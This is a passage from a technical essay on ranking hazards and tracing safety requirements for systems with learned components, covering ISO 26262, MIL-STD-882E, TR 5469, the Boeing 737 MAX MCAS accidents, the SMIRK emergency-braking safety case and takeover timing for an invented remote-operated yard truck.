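The calculation also assumes that the 20 people resemble future drivers. ISO 26262 assumes an average driver in suitable condition with ordinary training. In its code of practice for automated driving, EUCAR (2022), the car makers' European research council, also asks developers to check whether an elderly, motion-sick or acutely ill driver could still cope with a failure, and whether drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to the system. Test-track volunteers who expect something to happen provide poor evidence on either point.

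### The argument for lowering a rank

Lowering a hazard's rank because people can avert the harm assumes that they notice the problem, understand what it requires, have time to act, and then do the right thing. Each condition depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If 97 per cent of the people who reach each stage succeed at it, only 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent, get through all four. That is below the 90 per cent needed for C2, so the hazard is rated C3, even though each stage alone would fall well within C2.

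All four premises are often reasonable for a driver with hands on the wheel. If the car pulls to the left, the driver can feel it at once and correct it by steering right.

A remote driver cannot feel the vehicle's motion. The operator in the yard truck example watches six trucks, so each gets a sixth of the operator's attention if it is spread evenly. The operator will usually miss an event that lasts a second or two and triggers no alarm, which is enough for a C3 rating whatever the operator's skill. An alarm would help the operator notice the event, but the operator would still have to work out what is happening from cameras that may not show it. The time available has to cover the radio delay in both directions as well as the operator's reaction. The operator may also be unable to take the right action if the only commands are a new route and a stop.

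A remote operator is part of the system the company is designing, along with the screen, the radio link and the stop button. If analysts give a hazard a low rank because an operator can step in, they also lower the requirements on the equipment the operator needs to do so. It is safer to rank the hazard as if no operator were watching, and to treat the operator as a safeguard that needs its own requirements.

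Inattention mainly defeats the first premise. The lane-centring study for NHTSA therefore assessed partly automated cars twice, once with an engaged driver and once with an inattentive one. It treated the second case as foreseeable misuse. The study also assumed that lane centring switches itself off when it detects a disengaged driver, as in cars then on sale. The analysts recognised that this could leave neither the driver nor the system steering.

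At the next level of automation, drivers may look away until the car asks them to take over, so they depend on that request to notice when they need to act. EUCAR asks much the same sequence of questions for this case: whether drivers can perceive the car's signals quickly enough to react, whether they understand the limits of the function, for example in fog, and whether they respond when they have to. Developers may answer with tests on customers, expert assessments or both.

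If a vehicle has no driver, designers can't argue that the people inside will control a hazard. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* expects controllability to rise generally to C3 even earlier, starting at the level of automation that lets drivers look away, because the person in the car may be blind, disabled or untrained. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that the resulting higher safety levels apply to existing parts of the vehicle as well as the new software. A brake system that engineers designed for level B because a driver could compensate may now have to meet level D.

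People outside the vehicle may still be able to get out of the way. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes keeping the idea of averting harm but replacing the driver's contribution with "predictability" and "transferability". Predictability is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do, and transferability is how well the vehicle can fall back on its own resources. Predictability fits the score's original purpose because it still concerns people's reactions. EUCAR similarly considers whether other road users can react adequately to a car that brakes or steers abruptly.

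Transferability is a more doubtful reason for ranking a hazard lower, because the rank then depends on a fallback for which no one has yet set requirements. ISO 26262 already has a procedure for sharing a requirement between independent parts, each with its own integrity level. Using that procedure to account for a fallback seems better founded than simply reducing a score.

### How Boeing classified an automatic trim function

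The clearest example of this argument failing comes from aviation and involved conventional software, not AI. The Boeing 737 MAX's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow. It used one sensor at a time. On October 29, 2018 and March 10, 2019, false readings from a sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

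Aircraft designers classify a failure by its effect. A "major" failure may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. Controllability has no separate score, so designers judge how bad the effect would be partly from assumptions about the crew. Boeing classified an uncommanded activation of MCAS in normal flight as major.

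The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that classification in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the control column, trim the aircraft to relieve the force, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. It checked this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In the accidents, that fault also set off a device that noisily shakes the control column, along with warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews faced several problems at once rather than the single one Boeing had tested.

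Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, traced the consequences in their 2019 final report on the first crash, Lion Air flight 610. Because the failure was classified only as major, Boeing did not have to carry out a fault tree analysis or an FMEA for it, which might have exposed the mistake. The assumptions about pilots also made it seem acceptable to rely on a single sensor. If the failure had been classified as catastrophic, no single fault would have been allowed to cause it, and this rule would have limited the damage.

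Some people at Boeing had reason to doubt the assumptions, which included a pilot reaction time of about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to the US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020).

None of the four premises fully held in the crashes. The crews had many cues, but other alarms competed with the movement of the trim for their attention. The Lion Air pilots could hardly understand MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot trimmed the nose back up, so the crews never had time to resolve the problem. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the second crash, had been told about MCAS after the first. They switched off the electric trim, but then could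 not turn the manual trim wheel against the air loads.

The KNKT found Boeing's assumptions consistent with industry guidelines at the time, and one crew did cope with the failure. The evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft developed the same fault with different pilots and a third pilot in the cockpit. They cut off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. Of the three crews known to have faced the failure, only this one averted the harm. If 90 per cent of crews could have coped, the chance of two or more out of three failing to do so would have been about 3 per cent.

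When people cope with a hazard, the evidence that it exists may disappear, and no controllability score captures this effect. After that successful recovery, the crew's log entry did not mention that the column shaker had stayed on or that they had cut off the trim. The KNKT counts this omission among the factors in the crash, because neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how serious the fault was.

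Regulators were slow to drop the assumption that pilots would cope. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated the risk of letting the aircraft fly with a revised procedure. According to the committee's chairman at a hearing in December 2019, the agency had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds, and still estimated about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Ninety-nine per cent is also the limit for C1. A success rate that high can still be too low if the fault is common enough and the fleet is large.

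Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event, and never push harder than a pilot can counter with the column alone. Safety now depends much less on how quickly a crew diagnoses the fault.

Unlike the aviation scheme, ISO 26262 scores controllability separately, so a reviewer can see how much credit the analysts gave to people's ability to avoid harm and can work out the rank without that credit.

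### Ranking software by its authority

The US Defense Department's standard practice for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, takes a different approach to software. The current version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which amends the 2012 text. A working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, according to the department's status report *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024). A new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a standardisation council approved.

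For hazards in general, analysts combine one of four severity categories with a probability level. Where they have no suitable data, they choose the probability from verbal descriptions such as "remote". For software, however, the standard does not let them rely on severity and probability alone, because the failure probability of a single software function is so hard to determine. They combine severity with a software control category, which *MIL-STD-882E* defines by the software's autonomy, its authority to command, and the redundancy around it. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most critical:

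| Control category | What the software does | Index if it could kill | Index if it could cause a lost working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | 3 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 3 |
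| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no authority over anything that matters for safety | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much work the developers must do. At index 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 4 they do only safety testing. If they skip the work that index 1 calls for, the standard treats the remaining risk as high.

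For software that could kill, categories 1 and 2 have the same index, so developers cannot lower the index by arguing that somebody would have time to intervene. They have to change the design so that the software cannot complete a dangerous command by itself. If Boeing had used this scheme for MCAS and recognised that the function could bring down an aircraft, the dispute about how quickly pilots react would not have changed the index.

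The general part of the standard is also cautious about relying on people. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard into the "eliminated" row, and a potentially fatal hazard that is still present never ranks below medium. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, people's reactions alone can remove the need for any integrity level.

The second half of category 2 matters for remote control. A screen's software belongs in category 2 if the operator must react immediately to what the screen shows, even though the screen has no direct authority over the vehicle. For a fatal hazard, classifying the software as category 2 instead of influential raises the index from 3 to 1.

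The index is less useful for deciding which safeguards to build. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the military standard gives little detail on which measures suit each level of risk, and proposes using ISO 26262 alongside it.

### Ranking AI by its role and by what engineers know

MIL-STD-882E treats a learned model like any other software with the same authority. TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) gives an example classification that also depends on whether engineers have adequate methods for the technology.

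The usage level describes what the AI does:

- **A1:** The AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically.
- **A2:** The AI is part of such a system but cannot make its decisions automatically, as with some diagnostic functions.
- **B1 and B2:** Developers use the AI only to build the safety-related system. The function they build can make automated decisions at B1 but not at B2.
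- **C:** The AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly.
- **D:** The AI is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because developers have separated the two sufficiently.

Level C is easy to underestimate. One example is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose an emergency brake fails once in 10,000 uses. If a careful driving model triggers it once a year, it fails about once in 10,000 years. With a model that drives closer to obstacles and triggers it every day, the same brake fails about once every 27 years.

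The technology class has three grades. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards are insufficient, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that close the gap. In Class III, engineers cannot identify requirements and methods that would close it. Parts of a single component can fall into different classes. For example, the program libraries beneath a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

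According to the report, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing standards apply regardless of class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. A developer with a Class III model can therefore either find methods that justify moving the model to Class II or separate it from the safety function so thoroughly that it falls to level D.

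The scheme's weak point is the boundary between Classes II and III. It depends on what methods engineers know, so the same model could change class when someone publishes a better testing technique. It also depends on who decides whether a method is good enough, and a company that wants to sell the system has an interest in deciding that it is. The scheme is more useful for deciding whether a design is ready for a safety role than for ranking hazards.

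### Three hazards of the yard truck

ISO 26262 doesn't formally cover the invented yard truck. The scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* is limited to series production road vehicles, and the truck never leaves its fenced yard. A team could still borrow the scores. Suppose it uses them, and the software index in MIL-STD-882E, on three hazards:

- **Missed person:** The planner does not stop for someone in the truck's path while the operator is watching another truck.
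- **Cut corner:** The operator sends a wider route to keep the truck away from a group of workers. The planner cuts the corner, and a wing mirror knocks someone over.
- **Released stop:** The planner ends the operator's stop while a worker is repairing the truck.

The team assumes that people are close to moving trucks on almost every trip, but that any one truck needs repairs less than once a year. ISO 26262 also has an exposure scale by frequency, which rates these as E4 and E1. When a truck is moving at 15 kilometres per hour, the team expects at least 90 per cent of people in its path to step aside. It expects fewer to avoid a mirror that comes from behind, or to get out from under a truck that starts moving. All the numbers are invented.

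| Hazard | Severity + exposure + controllability | ISO 26262 level | MIL-STD-882E index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C | 1 |
| Cut corner | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | B | 3 |
| Released stop | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | A | 1 |

The missed person ranks first under both schemes, but the other two hazards change places. The ISO 26262 scores call for more effort on the cut corner than on the released stop because a corner can be cut on any trip. The military index does not account for how rarely anyone repairs a truck. It ranks the released stop equal first with the missed person because a released stop can kill and nothing can intervene between the planner and the brakes.

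The ISO 26262 order is defensible for a yard with six trucks, since each truck needs less than one repair a year and the accident has few chances to happen. But the exposure score refers to a single vehicle. A manufacturer that sells 600 trucks, each needing a repair every two years, should expect 300 repairs a year. The general hazard scale in MIL-STD-882E accounts for fleet size by describing each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet.

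A hazard's score could also change without any change to the truck. If workers start stopping the trucks on every shift in winter to wipe snow from the laser scanners, exposure to the released stop goes from E1 to E4, the total rises to 10, and the level rises from A to D. If the workers start wearing ear defenders and fewer than 90 per cent step out of the way in time, the missed-person hazard also reaches D.

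The TR 5469 scheme would not distinguish between the three hazards because they all come from the same learned planner. The planner belongs to level A1 because it decides automatically when to stop for people. If it is in Class III, the more basic problem under the scheme is that no known methods are sufficient for the job the designers have given it.

### Ranking without failure rates

None of these schemes requires an exact failure rate, which is sensible for learned components because they have no single failure rate. A model's error rate depends on what it encounters. The National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to produce more errors in rare cases in exchange for fewer in common ones. Suppose a model misses 0.1 per cent of people in ordinary clothing and 5 per cent of people who are crouching. If 1 per cent of the people it encounters are crouching, it misses about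 0.15 per cent overall. If a change in working practice raises that share to 20 per cent, it misses about 1.1 per cent, or seven times as many.

Data is even scarcer for AI coding agents inside the companies that develop them, so Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings. They argue that numbers based on the public record would have given a false impression of precision. They also considered modelling an accident as a series of steps, each with a probability, as others have done for cyberattacks. But there is no agreed way to divide a loss of control into steps, and there have been no catastrophic cases so far.

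A short period without any cases is weak evidence that a hazard is rare. If events happen at random at a constant rate, T years without one show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T a year. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a true rate of almost one a year.

A team that doesn't rank its hazards will still deal with some before others, probably the ones that are easiest to fix or that a manager happened to mention. An ordinal ranking needs only comparisons, and in some cases a team can make those without knowing any rates. If one hazard is at least as severe as another, at least as frequent and at least as hard to avert, it should rank at least as high.

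Ranking schemes agree when one hazard scores higher than another on all three measures, but such clear cases may be few. None of the three yard truck hazards outscores another on all three, which is why the schemes could disagree about them. Among the patterns that Carlucci and colleagues found, correlated drift weakens all of a company's safeguards together, while anchored review weakens mainly one. That is a reason to investigate drift early, but it doesn't show that drift is the greater risk, because nobody outside the companies knows how often either happens. Carlucci and colleagues leave the ranking to people inside a developer who can see its incident histories and its reviewers' workload.

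An ordinal ranking does the most harm when a low rank ends the investigation, as it largely did with MCAS. A team can reduce this danger by ranking each hazard twice, once assuming human intervention and once without it. If the two ranks differ by more than a level, the team needs evidence that people can intervene effectively before it relies on the lower one. Exposure estimates need evidence too. On the yard truck, the released stop could rank anywhere from A to D depending on how often workers get close to a stopped truck, which an observer could count in a week.

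## From a hazard to a design requirement and back

Once a team has ranked its hazards, it has to turn each one into requirements that engineers can build and test. The first step, reversing the hazard to get a safety constraint, is easy. In the invented yard-truck example, hazard H-2 is that the truck moves while someone is working on it or is between it and its trailer. The constraint is that the truck must stay still while anyone is in either position.

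The constraint applies to the whole system, including the operator and the radio network, so the team still has to decide what each part will do. If the team records each decision, an engineer can trace a hazard to the test that covers it, or a failed test to the people that failure could endanger. Engineers call this traceability.

### Dividing a constraint among people and parts

In one of the truck's accident scenarios, the operator ends a stop while a worker is in the gap between truck and trailer, which no camera covers. Several parts of the system could help prevent this:

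- The operator could ask the worker over the radio before ending the stop.
- A learned detector could look for people in the gap.
- The brake controller, which is conventional software, could refuse to release the brakes until the detector reports that the gap is clear.
- New hardware could include a camera aimed at the gap, or a key that workers pull out before stepping in and without which the brakes cannot release.

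Hong and colleagues would assign at least one technical or human controller to every constraint. If a learned component is involved, it also matters how much of the constraint it has to handle. The rule "no release without a clear report" belongs in the brake controller, where engineers can test every branch of the program. The learned detector then only has to detect whether a person is in the picture, a task nobody knows how to write as a rule.

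Each part also needs an owner. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), a framework developed at Siemens, sorts the causes of AI risk partly by where they arise. The developer is mainly responsible for problems inside the AI software, while problems with the whole application, such as a poor description of the operating conditions, also need people who know the field. For example, the truck's developers can retrain the detector, but the yard staff know where people stand when they disconnect a hose.

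### What makes a requirement testable

No test could show whether the truck meets the requirement "The truck shall reliably detect people." A testable requirement has a condition, an action, a limit and a time. For example, if the operator ends a stop while a person is in the gap (condition), the truck shall keep its brakes on (action) until the gap has been clear for 10 seconds (time), in at least 999 out of 1,000 such cases (limit).

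Requirements for conventional software often set no limit on failures, because a program that violates a requirement has a bug that someone can fix. A learned detector, however, will sometimes miss a person. Without a limit, testers must either reject it at the first miss or decide for themselves how many misses are acceptable.

A requirement can also be easy to test but have little to do with safety. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) give the example of a data set that must contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated would rightly fail, but 10,000 annotated images of an empty road would pass. In their method, reviewers therefore also check that each data requirement is linked to a higher-level requirement on the AI system, because a count without such a link is probably arbitrary.

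### One hazard from end to end

This is how the team might record the scenario with the worker in the gap. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Entry for the yard truck |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The truck moves while someone is working on it, or between it and its trailer (H-2) |
| Unsafe control action | The operator ends a stop while a worker is in the gap |
| Constraint | The truck must stay still while anyone is in the gap |
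| System requirement | If the operator ends a stop while a person is in the gap, the truck keeps its brakes on until the gap has been clear for 10 seconds, in at least 999 out of 1,000 cases |
| Component requirements | **Camera:** covers the whole gap. **Detector:** wrongly reports the gap clear for 10 seconds on end in at most 9 out of 10,000 cases. **Brake controller:** releases only after 10 seconds of unbroken "clear" reports, and treats a pause of more than half a second as a person present. **Operator:** asks the worker before ending the stop |
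| Data requirement | Images of people standing, crouching and lying in the gap, by day and night, in rain and snow; no worker appears in both the training and the test data |
| Test | End a stop with a dummy in the gap, in every posture and kind of weather; separately, freeze the detector's reports |
| Evidence in operation | A log of every refused release, and a monthly check with a dummy |

The system may fail in at most 10 out of 10,000 cases. The detector is allowed nine of these failures, which leaves one for the camera and brake controller combined. The operator's question gets no numerical credit, because the requirement applies to cases in which the operator has already made the mistake.

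The detector's share is hard to verify, because the team would need more than 3,300 independent cases without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector stays within it. The team could give the key a larger role instead. If workers pull it out 19 times out of 20, the detector can be wrong 20 times as often, in 18 out of 1,000 cases, and the team needs only about 170 cases without a failure. But this assumes that workers are no more likely to forget the key when they are hard to see. On a dark, wet night, a worker in a hurry may well be hard to see and also forget the key.

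### Reading the table backwards

Suppose the truck releases its brakes in a test with a crouching dummy in the rain. The row above the test shows which data the detector should have had. If nobody collected pictures of people crouching in the rain, the team knows to collect them. If the pictures are there, the detector has failed to learn from them, and adding more may not help. The team then moves up to the component requirements to see whether another part could do some of the detector's work. The top row shows the harm that could result, which gives the yard manager a reason to make the key compulsory in the meantime.

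If the truck fails the test with frozen reports, the links lead to the brake controller instead. An engineer can correct the controller's program without changing the data.

Retraining the detector invalidates the entries that depend on the old model. The team has to repeat the tests with the dummy, and the log of refused releases no longer counts as evidence about the detector in use. The checks on the camera's view and the brake controller's response to frozen reports remain valid. If the truck uses the same detector to avoid people in its path (H-1), the team also has to repeat the tests for H-1, even if it retrained the model only to recognise crouching workers. The table for H-2 doesn't show this on its own, so the team needs links from each component to every hazard that depends on it.

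Such links can also expose conflicts between requirements. If snow covers the camera, the brake controller will block every release, and the truck may be standing in the fire lane (H-3). The measure that protects the worker then takes control away from the operator. The design therefore needs a way for someone at the truck to look into the gap and release the brakes by hand.

The last row is also ambiguous, because six months without a refused release could mean either that operators never make the mistake or that the detector never picks up the workers. The monthly check with a dummy is meant to show which is true.

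### From a limit on the system to a limit on the model

A system can meet a strict safety limit without a nearly perfect model if it has several chances to detect something. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) demonstrates this with an alert that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

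As the aircraft approaches, the model examines 12 images. The component confirms the sign if the model finds it in at least six of them, so it misses the sign if the model fails on seven or more. If the model fails on each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

The formula reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 in 100,000. The model must therefore find the sign in at least 90 per cent of test images, a requirement the developers can test.

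The assumption that the failures are independent is weak, because the images come from one camera, moments apart, and the model always gives the same answer to the same image. If it misses a dirty sign once, it may well miss it 12 times. In the extreme case, where the failures always occur together, a model that meets the 90 per cent requirement would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

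Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and defends the assumption only as a way to set requirements. Testers must use realistic image sequences and check the limits for both single images and whole taxi operations. The defence is reasonable, but it fails if a developer tests only single images to save money. Dependence between images is a bigger problem for the yard truck, because a crouching worker may hardly move for 10 seconds. The detector's limit in the table therefore applies to whole 10-second periods.

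Pai's requirements also cover only missed signs. He notes that they are too optimistic until someone adds false alarms and wrongly classified signs.

### Where the chain weakens for learned components

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists several problems with verifying learned components, three of which weaken particular links in the table.

Without a prior specification, an engineer can trace the detector's requirement only as far as its training data. In the brake controller, the engineer can point to the lines of code that handle a pause in the reports.

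Engineers cannot separate the detector's behaviour into parts, so the link between a measure and its effect is weak too. For example, adding 500 images of people in the rain to the training data may also change how the detector responds to people in sunshine.

Limited test coverage weakens the link between a requirement and its test. Testers of conventional software base some tests on the problem and others on the structure of the program. The program's structure partly matches the problem's, which makes testing efficient because a tester can see, for example, that the program treats all pauses over half a second alike. A tester cannot tell from a neural network's structure whether it will treat two crouching workers in different jackets alike.

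Requirements on data, performance and operating conditions fill part of the gap. Data requirements matter because "What is not in the data cannot be learned" (TR 5469). However, training can fail to produce the intended behaviour even from a well-designed data set.

Data requirements also guard against misleading test results. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of driving data in which the training and test recordings often come from the same places. When researchers split the data by location, road-mapping systems performed significantly worse. Some of their earlier success had apparently come from training on the same streets they were tested on.

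Performance requirements don't depend on how the model works, which is their strength. But TR 5469 warns that a single figure can hide safety problems. A separate limit for each posture would stop the yard truck's detector from passing overall while missing most people lying down, though it would require more tests.

Requirements on operating conditions reduce what the team has to show. If the trucks run only under floodlights, the detector does not have to work in the dark, but someone or something has to stop the trucks when the lights fail. The team also needs to check during operation that its assumptions still hold, and intervene when they do not.

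### The SMIRK safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies rarely publish theirs in full. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that starts with defining the scope and ends with deploying the model. The method yields 34 items of evidence, including requirements, data sets and test logs.

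They limited the operating conditions to a rural road in clear daylight, with the car going no faster than 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. The driver can still brake in the first case but can do nothing about the second.

The top requirement is that SMIRK starts emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned the "if" into a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and the "only if" into a requirement to reject objects unlike anything in the training data. They then set six performance requirements, four robustness requirements and a longer list of data requirements, with a matrix showing which data requirements support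 which of the others.

SMIRK uses one network to find pedestrians and another, the anomaly detector, to reject unfamiliar images. These are the results on data that the developers had not used for training:

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
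| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK easily met the other two performance requirements, on the accuracy of the pedestrian's position and on speed.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the anomaly detector meets all the requirements. For the last row, however, the requirement allows two or more misses in only 1 per cent of sequences, while the test report uses a limit of 3 per cent. Neither version meets the requirements as written, because the network alone produces too many false detections and adding the anomaly detector produces too many repeated misses.

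The anomaly detector also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. In the published breakdown for all distances, more than 90% of the additional misses were images of men, and the only man in this data set was a construction worker. The developers had trained the anomaly detector on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so it probably rejected the worker as unfamiliar. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one such mistake could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

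Following the links backwards leads to a requirement that the data include every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions. The full dataset included every type, but the training set did not. Borg and colleagues had deliberately used different pedestrian figures for training and testing, so that the model would be tested on figures that were not in its training data. This made the test better, but the requirement should have specified which types the training data had to include.

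An overall limit hid SMIRK's poor performance on another group. With the anomaly detector, it missed 22 per cent of pedestrians who were only partly in the picture. Borg and colleagues recorded this in the log of known errors that AMLAS requires.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed when it hit them. Both collision tests count as passes because the top requirement sets a condition under which the car must start braking, but no limit on the speed of impact.

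Some of the detections counted as failures were harmless. Most of the remaining false detections were of distant children whom the network had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been right.

SMIRK is an early example with eight human figures in a simulator, so its error rates don't carry over to real roads. It is still useful because outsiders can check every step from the hazards to the results.

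### What ISO/PAS 8800 and later work add

When Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, the car industry had no finished standard for AI safety. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) now fills that gap. It works alongside ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division between standards to a model that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. The first step is to decide where ISO 26262 still applies. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model and the AI system around it, and engineers allocate safety requirements to both from the level above.

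Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should also derive AI safety requirements from weaknesses found in operation, as well as from the intended functions, the expected inputs and the safety analysis, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). On the yard truck, a release refused because of a tarpaulin could lead to a new requirement on the detector as well as a note in the log.

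The largest addition concerns data. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm explain that ISO/PAS 8800 gives data sets their own life cycle, from requirements through design and verification to maintenance. Developers analyse the data for hazards throughout, for instance with STPA or a fault tree. The specification also lists properties a data set should have, including completeness, independence and traceability. If SMIRK's developers had analysed their training data this way, they might have asked what would happen if it contained no construction workers.

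ISO/PAS 8800 is less helpful for setting the AI's error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already derived these rates from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Pai's calculation covers this step for one aircraft alert with a simple voting rule, but the step would be much harder for a planner that chooses a path through traffic.

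*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, and emphasises that a safety argument for a component means little outside the wider system and its surroundings. The two SMIRK collisions, for example, happened even though the network had recognised both pedestrians.

### Whether links help when the analysis is wrong

A team can fill in every row of a traceability table and still be wrong about the hazard. The yard truck's control structure omits the fire officer, so the table does too, and an auditor who checks only for broken links will not notice. A complete table may even make things worse, because it looks like the result of careful thought.

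Defenders of traceability reply that the links put a team's assumptions where others can challenge them. Pai's work supports this. He took his aircraft example from a study published in 2024 and found what he considers a mistake in its fault tree. The study treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, although an alert can also be missing when all the equipment is working. It also allowed the model a miss rate of 19 per cent per image, with five detections enough to confirm a sign. By Pai's formula, that component would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit he uses. He could correct the study because it included its fault tree and numbers.

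The reply is convincing for wrong entries but much less so for missing ones. A reader can dispute a figure of 19 per cent, but nobody will notice that the fire officer is missing until someone thinks of one. The reply also depends on a reader with the time, skill and independence to object, and inside a company the people who check the links are often those who made them. Reviewers would therefore do well to start with accidents and near misses elsewhere and ask where each would appear in the table, before checking whether the rows connect.

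### How well machine-learning projects keep their links

The evidence on this is mostly indirect. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, describes a study of 110 open-source machine-learning applications. Their developers logged events less often than developers of ordinary software in Java, C#, C or C++, but more often than developers of Android apps. Logging is only one part of traceability, and few of these applications are likely to be safety-critical, so companies that make safety-critical products such as brakes may do better.

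*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) explains that common record-keeping systems store the versions of data sets and models, but not what happened to each example during training. Other tools prevent anyone from altering the records, which doesn't help if the right events were never recorded. After an accident in the gap, the yard truck's developers might know which data set they had used but be unable to show whether the detector had trained on a particular picture of a crouching worker.

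SMIRK suggests that tracing hazards to design requirements and back is hard even for a willing team. Borg and colleagues formally inspected the system and data requirements, but the limit on repeated misses still differs between two parts of the safety case. They also linked the test on partly visible pedestrians to the data requirement on viewing angles instead of the one on partial views.

Keeping the evidence was also difficult. The data set takes up 185 gigabytes, and none of the project partners offered to store it for the long term. After lengthy negotiations, the non-profit AI Sweden agreed to store it. The industrial partners were also so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. This would make it hard for an investigator to find the person who could explain why 1 per cent had become 3 per cent.

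## How much time a takeover needs

Whether a person can take over in time depends on how fast the danger develops and how fast the person can act. Designers can estimate both before they build the system.

The recoverable set contains every state from which some available action still avoids harm. Control theorists study similar sets under the name "viability kernels". When the invented yard truck drives towards a person who is standing still, its state consists of its speed v and its distance from the person. If the brakes act at once and slow the truck at a rate a, it stops within v²/(2a). If t seconds pass first, it travels a further vt, so the stopping distance is

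vt + v²/(2a).

The delay t depends on who sends the stop command, so each controller has its own recoverable set. A truck can be in a state from which its on-board computer could still avoid the collision but a remote operator could not. Once the truck is outside a controller's set, that controller can no longer prevent it from hitting the person, even if the stop button works perfectly.

### Where the seconds go

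Suppose the yard manager wants to raise the speed limit from 15 km/h to about 29 km/h, which is 8 metres per second. The truck can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The design team divides the delay into six steps. All the times are invented:

| Step | Remote stop | On-board stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the sensors pick up the person | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Alert: an alarm gets the operator's attention | 0.3 s | – |
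| Understanding: the operator works out what is happening | 1.5 s | – |
| Decision: the operator chooses to stop and presses the button | 0.9 s | – |
| Transmission: video reaches the operator and the command comes back | 0.5 s | – |
| Physical response: the brakes begin to act | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 3.5 s | 0.3 s |

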